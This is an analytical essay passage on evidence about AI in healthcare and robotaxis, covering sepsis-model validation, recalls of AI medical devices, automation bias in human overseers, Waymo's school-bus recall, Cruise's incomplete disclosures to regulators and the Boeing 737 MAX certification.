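A large hospital could have gathered enough patients for this result within weeks, instead of waiting three years. To estimate the share of sepsis cases a model catches to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 90 patients with sepsis, which means about 1,400 admissions at Michigan's rate. It could run the model without showing doctors the scores, so that a bad prediction would put nobody at risk, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

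Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site.

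The new model still raises many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The study left out the 10 to 30 percent of cases in which patients developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. It measured predictions and did not test whether the model saved lives.

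This outside test appeared more than three years after the release. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

Developers' own test results sometimes closely match those of outside studies. Epic's model for detecting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79 in outside studies, compared with 0.80 in the company's tests. Its end-of-life model scored 0.89 in the company's tests but 0.76 in outside studies. A hospital can't tell whether the developer's results are reliable for the model it has bought until someone else tests it.

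### Recalls and the TruDi reports

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to test it on patients. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a series of products can share the same gap in evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how this has filled the market with tools that nobody has shown to benefit patients.

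*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices were involved in 182 recalls, and 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company and some other differences.

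These figures are less alarming than they may sound. About 97 percent of the devices got through their first year without a recall. The 182 recalls count a single problem once for each device it affects. Many of the devices were also new, so any later recalls had not happened yet, which inflates the share of recalls that came early. But the count omits software corrections that companies did not label as recalls, and a device with no recall may have an unnoticed fault.

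The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is suggestive but not firm. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices. Companies had recalled 2.6 percent of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Part of this difference may come from the kind of product, since devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. For a typical combined device, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9 percent risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 percent with one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

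A device may also have been tested in a poor study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 13 of 43 recalled devices had reported a clinical study, but only four of those gave details of the study's design. The problems most often reported for recalled products concerned how people used the device, and a test on stored scans would miss many of these.

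The TruDi Navigation System shows how little a regulator may be able to tell after a device changes. It helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a Reuters investigation, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events after it. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

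All of these reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete and can't establish blame by themselves. Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system, its AI and any injury.

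Reports rose from 8 to at least 100, which is about nine times as many per year. But surgeons may have used the device much more often after 2021, or become more willing to report problems. Nobody can calculate rates without the number of operations in each period. The figures justify an investigation, but they are poor evidence that the AI injured anyone.

Comparing the versions with and without AI before release could have made the question easier to answer. A maker that adds AI to an existing device, like one that updates a car, relies on the old version's record and a belief that the new one is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the FDA's "substantial equivalence" among several rules built on this idea, and note that these rules don't specify how much weight to give the belief. For TruDi, engineers could have measured how accurately each version located an instrument in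 a model of a skull. This test might have revealed a large position error without endangering a patient, though it would not have established the risk of a stroke.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from predictions that companies publish before release and outsiders check afterwards. A company would state how well its system should perform, on which patients or roads, and by what measure. An outside team would test that claim at several sites, using data the company had never seen, and publish the result, good or bad. The team would repeat the measurements after the system had been in use for a year.

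If the two sets of results agreed for most products, regulators could trust approval before use much more. If they often differed as widely as they did for Epic's first sepsis model, approval should be provisional. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence, which would give companies a strong reason to collect it.

A robotaxi company could publish the injury rate it expects in a new city before it starts service there, then compare it with the actual rate over the first several million miles. Deaths would be too rare to check this way. Blackouts that stop a whole fleet would be too, because a thousand cars caught in the same blackout count as a single trial.

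## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

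There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, so the Waymo car behaved no worse than the traffic around it. But the car had already stopped in the right place and sent a sensible question, and the human agent's answer made things worse. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent gave the wrong answer. One incident is weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes, because the error rate depends on how many similar questions they answer correctly.

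### Rare errors and tired eyes

In an invented example, an overseer checks 1,000 outputs from a machine, 10 of which are wrong. She catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct outputs. That means she catches 6 errors, misses 4, and flags about 50 of the 990 correct outputs, so 6 of her roughly 56 flags are right. The table shows how these results change if the machine makes more or fewer errors while her two rates stay the same.

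| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 57% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | About 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.6 on average | 0.4 on average | About 50 | 1% |

Whether her work helps depends on what happens after a flag. If a colleague takes a second look at each flagged output, a hospital pays for 56 extra checks and prevents up to six errors, which is probably a bargain in cancer screening. But suppose nobody takes a second look, and she replaces every output she flags with her own answer. She corrects the 6 errors she caught and spoils about 50 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises from 10 to about 54. She reduces the total only if the machine's error rate, *e*, is high enough:

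0.60 × *e* > 0.05 × (1 − *e*), so *e* must be above about 7.7%

This treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital might reasonably accept many unnecessary follow-ups to avoid missing one tumour.

Her 60 percent may also fall as the machine improves. If she checks 100 outputs a day and the machine is wrong once in 100, she has about one error to find every day. If it is wrong once in 10,000, she has about one every five months. She may never hear about an error she missed, and for months at a time her checks find nothing. Uber's operator in Tempe had driven the same route 73 times before the crash. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

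The better machine is still usually safer. In 10,000 outputs it makes one error, which the overseer may well miss, while the worse machine makes 100, of which she misses 40. The danger comes when a company assumes she will catch the rare error and therefore removes another safeguard.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

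Independent doctors who did not know which group was which marked the reasoning. The group with the flawed advice scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only half of the first group's cases, so if those errors did not affect scores in the other half, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, and doctors who had not taken it might have done even worse.

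Sánchez reviews an experiment with mammograms that found a larger effect. Its 27 radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how to rate each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

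People can also miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. In another study in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. If this happens in ordinary practice, a hospital can't treat the radiologist as an independent backup for the AI, because she is less likely to find the cancers it misses than she would be without it.

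These experiments gave doctors wrong advice far more often than real products do, and no patient depended on the answers, so they probably exaggerate the total harm that wrong advice does in a hospital. They may still underestimate how easily a doctor misses each error, since doctors who see a mistake in every second or third case have good reason to become suspicious. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors did about equally badly when the same wrong advice seemed to come from a human expert, so the weakness is not specific to advice from machines.

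Citations might help doctors catch an AI assistant's mistakes, because doctors can check the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

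In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. When the doctors thought that none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors may have found support more readily on questions where they were already unsure. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explanations in general, because an explanation that makes a correct answer easier to accept can do the same for a wrong one.

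Hiding the assistant's sources from doctors would probably do more harm than good. When doctors were wrong and the assistant was right, they adopted the right answer 77 percent of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34 percent of the time if none did. It might be better to check automatically whether each source supports the answer before a doctor sees it.

Other evidence suggests that expertise can protect people from bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which AI explanations improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly. Together with the Pakistani trial, this suggests that medical knowledge often helps but that a hospital can't count on it.

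### When correcting the machine takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people in the United States. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared all the figures themselves and planted the errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure.

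Having to type a correction made people accept more wrong figures. Bengio and colleagues report this but leave out that overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68 percent for people who had to type a correction and 66 percent for those who did not, because the first group also rejected fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancel out for emissions data, but they would not in a hospital that requires a written explanation only when a radiologist disagrees with the AI, because a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary second look. The hospital could ask for a short reason whether the radiologist agrees or disagrees, so that agreeing is no longer quicker.

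Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical might not improve their work. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, but it may have been too small.

The type of error made the biggest difference. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A typical overseer's overall catch rate therefore combines very different rates for different types of error. Someone who reliably notices a garbled report may still miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis if she lacks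 the knowledge to see why it is wrong.

### Experts at their own work

Most participants in Beck's experiment had no stake in the answers, and the same is true of much of the research. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used paid crowd workers, who earn more by working fast, or gave experts a task outside their normal work. The few of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on the kind of task they normally do.

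This is a small group of studies, and experts differ from crowd workers in both knowledge and motivation, so the review can't establish which matters more. The mammogram experiment also shows that experts can make serious mistakes on a familiar task. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers directly to hospitals.

The best evidence from real work comes from Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Sánchez gives the final results.

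| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do. The second row matters most for oversight because it includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. If radiologists had relaxed so much that they overlooked what the AI failed to mark, these cancers should have become more common. Instead they became slightly less common, though this could be due to chance. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because of the AI, as the British readers did, but the extra cancers the AI helped find at least made up for them.

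The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It covered one AI system in one national programme. Within those limits, it is much stronger evidence than any of the experiments with planted errors, because it followed real patients and the AI made mistakes at its actual rate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI. In 9.1 percent of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it, and in 0.6 percent the reverse happened. The low rate of new errors is reassuring for patients, but it could mean either that the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes or that the AI made few.

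Overseers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76 percent, those without it 74, and the model alone 92. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

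Sánchez suggests that the Swedish radiologists gained from AI, while the doctors with GPT-4 barely did, because the radiologists could check its output more easily. A radiologist can judge a spot that AI has marked on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis that AI has proposed in confident prose takes a doctor nearly as much thought as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the emissions experiment, in which people caught the errors they could see and missed those they had to work out. A check that seems easy can still fail, as one did in Austin.

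### Do doctors lose their own skills?

An overseer can correct a machine only if she can still do the work herself. A 2025 study at four Polish centres raised doubts about whether doctors keep that ability once they use AI. Its 19 experienced doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, not 6 percent as Bengio and colleagues state.

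The doctors may have lost some skill or started looking less carefully, but differences in the patients or the season could also explain part of the fall. The study covered only 1,443 examinations and had no comparison group.

Norwegian researchers have since published a larger study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

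| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Their rate still looks higher after it was removed, but almost all of that gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination.

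Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary, which would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI more than one that keeps it. Doctors who must notice when the AI misses a growth are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they use it regularly.

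The Norwegian result is also consistent with a real loss. For the experienced doctors, plausible effects range from a small improvement to a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Lasting loss of skill is therefore unproven, but until there is better evidence, regular practice without AI seems a sensible precaution, and a hospital could use the results to check whether its own doctors are getting worse.

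### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Ben Green argued in a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. When critics point to the algorithm's errors, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision.

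In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials examined the applications that the tax authority's model scored as risky. This human oversight did little to protect the families, but it helped make the process look careful.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires much less, because a provider must make effective oversight possible but need not measure how many errors real overseers catch.

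One objection is that Green's rule would not test existing methods. Officials and doctors make mistakes without AI, often with nobody checking them, and a demand for proof could keep a better system out of use. Sweden's radiologists would have missed cancers while waiting for that proof. But MASAI shows that the evidence Green asks for can be collected. A fair version of his rule would compare the combined performance of the person and the machine with that of whatever they replace, so an agency would not have to show that its overseers are nearly perfect.

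Cost is a more serious difficulty, since few agencies can afford a trial with 100,000 people. A result from one country or product also may not hold for another. Even MASAI, which showed that radiologists and one AI system worked well together, did not show whether the radiologists would notice if an update made the system worse. To judge that, a hospital needs to know how many of the system's errors its overseers catch.

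### Testing the overseers

A hospital could find out by planting known errors in ordinary work and revealing each one before it could affect a patient. As with the sepsis model, about 90 planted errors are enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If one scan in 100 contains a planted error, the test requires 9,000 scans. Ten radiologists who each read 80 scans a day would finish in just over two working weeks.

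Planting errors at a rate of one in 10,000 would be more realistic, but the same team would need about four and a half years to complete the test. A practical test therefore has to include more errors than real work does, which may keep the overseers unusually alert. If they still catch only 60 percent, the hospital learns that it can't depend on them, but a result of 95 percent is less informative because they might do worse when errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too much on AI.

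The same method could compare different ways of helping overseers, such as having them form an opinion before they see the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first. But the doctors in the experiment with citations had all written down an answer beforehand, and they still gave up the right one in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI's mistake.

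Warnings about particular answers may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points.

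The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. In real use, models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the doctor even more confident in a wrong answer. A trial using the models' own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

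Remote assistance for cars should be easier to test than medicine. Waymo could replay recorded scenes to its agents, mixed in with live requests, and publish how often they answered correctly. It could also give more weight to the safer reply. An agent who wrongly says that a bus has its signals on makes the car wait for a minute, but one who wrongly says "No" may send it towards a child. After a "No", the car could stay where it is until a second agent agrees or the bus folds in its stop arms. That would mean more requests for a service whose staff fell behind during the San Francisco blackout, and two agents looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake. A replay test could measure how often the second agent catches the first one's mistake.

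## Are faults reported, independently checked and fixed after release?

A regulator that allows early release relies on faults being corrected afterwards. Someone has to notice and report each fault, someone with no stake in the outcome has to examine it, and the fix has to work. Supporters of early release point out that a company can now correct thousands of cars in a fortnight without recalling any to a garage. Supporters of proof before use doubt that a company will look hard for faults that could stop its sales. People who want to reform organisations think the result depends on how honest the company is with itself and its regulator. The best evidence comes from a few cases that went badly enough to attract investigators, so it probably makes correction look less reliable than it usually is.

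### The school-bus recall

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update in wide use by mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past to clear the road. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself.

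| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car passes a bus in the first incident that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The correction reaches the whole fleet in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since August |
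| 1 December | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

Waymo fixed the fault quickly. It finished updating every car eight weeks after the first incident, before it filed the recall. It also found the September incident by monitoring its own fleet, though nobody had issued a ticket for it.

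It is harder to tell whether the correction worked. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district, Austin ISD, complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the update did not reach the last cars until the 17th. The five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence that the correction failed.

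The 1 December incident is better evidence because every car had the update by then. A district official told Fox Business that the incident showed the changes had not resolved the problem (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March 2026.

One possible explanation is that the cars had more than one problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Waymo may not have known of a citation for some of the others, but some may have had a different cause. In December the company collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to their signals, which suggests it was not relying on the first correction alone. In January a car passed a bus because a remote assistant gave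 it the wrong answer, which no change to the prediction method would have prevented.

### What the November 2026 query can and cannot show

NHTSA's query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished the update in November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

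The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. In its recall filing, Waymo linked no collisions to the fault.

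If most incidents happened after the update, that could mean very different things. Suppose NHTSA counted 25 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update was complete and 35 afterwards (invented numbers).

| When the 35 later incidents happened | Incidents per school week before | Incidents per school week after |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the 35 school weeks up to the query | 1.9 | 1.0 |
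| All within the first 15 school weeks, up to the end of March | 1.9 | 2.3 |

In the first case, the correction roughly halved the problem. In the second, it had no effect for months, and something else stopped the incidents in the spring. Waymo's reply fits the second case better, although a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The rates would also look better if Waymo's cars were meeting many more buses by 2026, as they probably were because the service was growing. Without the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars met, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell which explanation is right.

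The same gap undermines comparisons with human drivers. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district, compared with a few dozen by Waymo, but human drivers make up nearly all the traffic. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group met.

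Austin's school police also complained that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept reoffending. The comparison is partly misleading because it sets one person's record against a whole fleet's. But the complaint has some merit, since all the cars run the same software and the first ticket was evidence that any of them could commit the same violation.

### Whether to stop while fixing the fault

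The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so local officials could issue tickets but not order a pause.

Waymo has been more cautious about other faults. In 2026 it recalled software that might drive its cars into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, and that it restricted freeway driving as an interim measure after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Restrictions like these limit a taxi company's business, but less than suspending service across a whole city for eight hours every school day would.

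A complete stop in Austin may have been more than the problem required. If Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, replacing them with human drivers for eight hours a day would also put people at risk. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses. Waymo could have done either before it knew why the cars were passing buses. I think the case for some restriction was strong, because the company knew about the behaviour and the people at risk were children.

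### What Cruise left out

Waymo's engineers found the fault and described it in a public filing. Faults are much harder to correct when a company withholds the most important fact.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi ran over the woman and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and, about a twentieth of a second later, started to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

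The car's safe fallback was to pull over, which made the woman's injuries worse. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. By 3:45 the next morning, someone had written in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Cruise gave different people different accounts over the rest of that day.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise told or showed them |
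|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The department says Cruise did not disclose the dragging. Cruise's investigators mention internet problems during the meeting |
| NHTSA, by video call | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video whose crucial part did not play |
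| NHTSA, in writing | A crash report without the dragging, although Cruise sent a copy of the full video the same day |

More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of these discussions. The company's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft account that left it out. Cruise left it out again in a second report to NHTSA, ten days after the crash. The company first included the dragging in a report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

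The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty. Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads until the state suspended its permits on 24 October, and those cars might have pulled over in the same way after another crash. The chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event", which may have been true, but the company knew of the hazard and chose to keep operating. That was an ethical failure, even if some of the information was missing because of a bad connection.

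Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, as Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA*. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators, including the chief executive, left, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million, after finding that four crash reports needed more detail. It later admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

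The two fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, but losing its permits was a serious penalty. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because of its poor disclosure, rather than the crash. This should encourage other companies to be candid, provided they expect regulators to find out about anything they leave out. California's regulator found out only because another government agency told it.

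Cruise's own inquiry also has limits as evidence. Its investigators interviewed employees and contractors but not the officials Cruise had briefed, and they did not examine safety engineering. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The reports are still damning, and most of what the public knows about the company's conduct comes from them.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

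An honest report is less useful if the people who check it depend on the company. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where people who depended on Boeing checked the design. The plane's software did not use AI. Programmers wrote it to explicit requirements, and in the two fatal crashes it largely did what those requirements specified.

Boeing had about 1,500 employees who did certification work for the FAA. The company paid their salaries and managed their careers, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules.

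MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two crews lost control. The crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical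 pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention the system.

These failures occurred before release, but the FAA's response to the first crash shows that correction after release can fail too. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to handle a false activation and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The interim measure assumed that pilots would catch a false activation, the same assumption that had failed in the original design.

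Correcting the Boeing 737 MAX took much longer once regulators insisted on checking the changes thoroughly. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, and authorities in Europe, Canada and Brazil reviewed the changes themselves. Congress also gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

Regulators can use a company's engineers, but those engineers should not make the final decision. For Waymo's school-bus correction, the company's committees decided what to change and when a recall was necessary, and the company validated the new software itself. NHTSA could demand information, but it did not open a query into the remedy until almost a year after the update was complete.

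The NTSB is more independent than NHTSA, and its investigation of the Austin incidents may explain more than the recall did. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will have replaced the software many times. The NTSB also has no power to order a fix. Koopman lists six of its recommendations on automated vehicles, dating back to 2015, for which the board rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. NHTSA can order a fix but depends heavily on what companies tell it.

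### Who must report an incident

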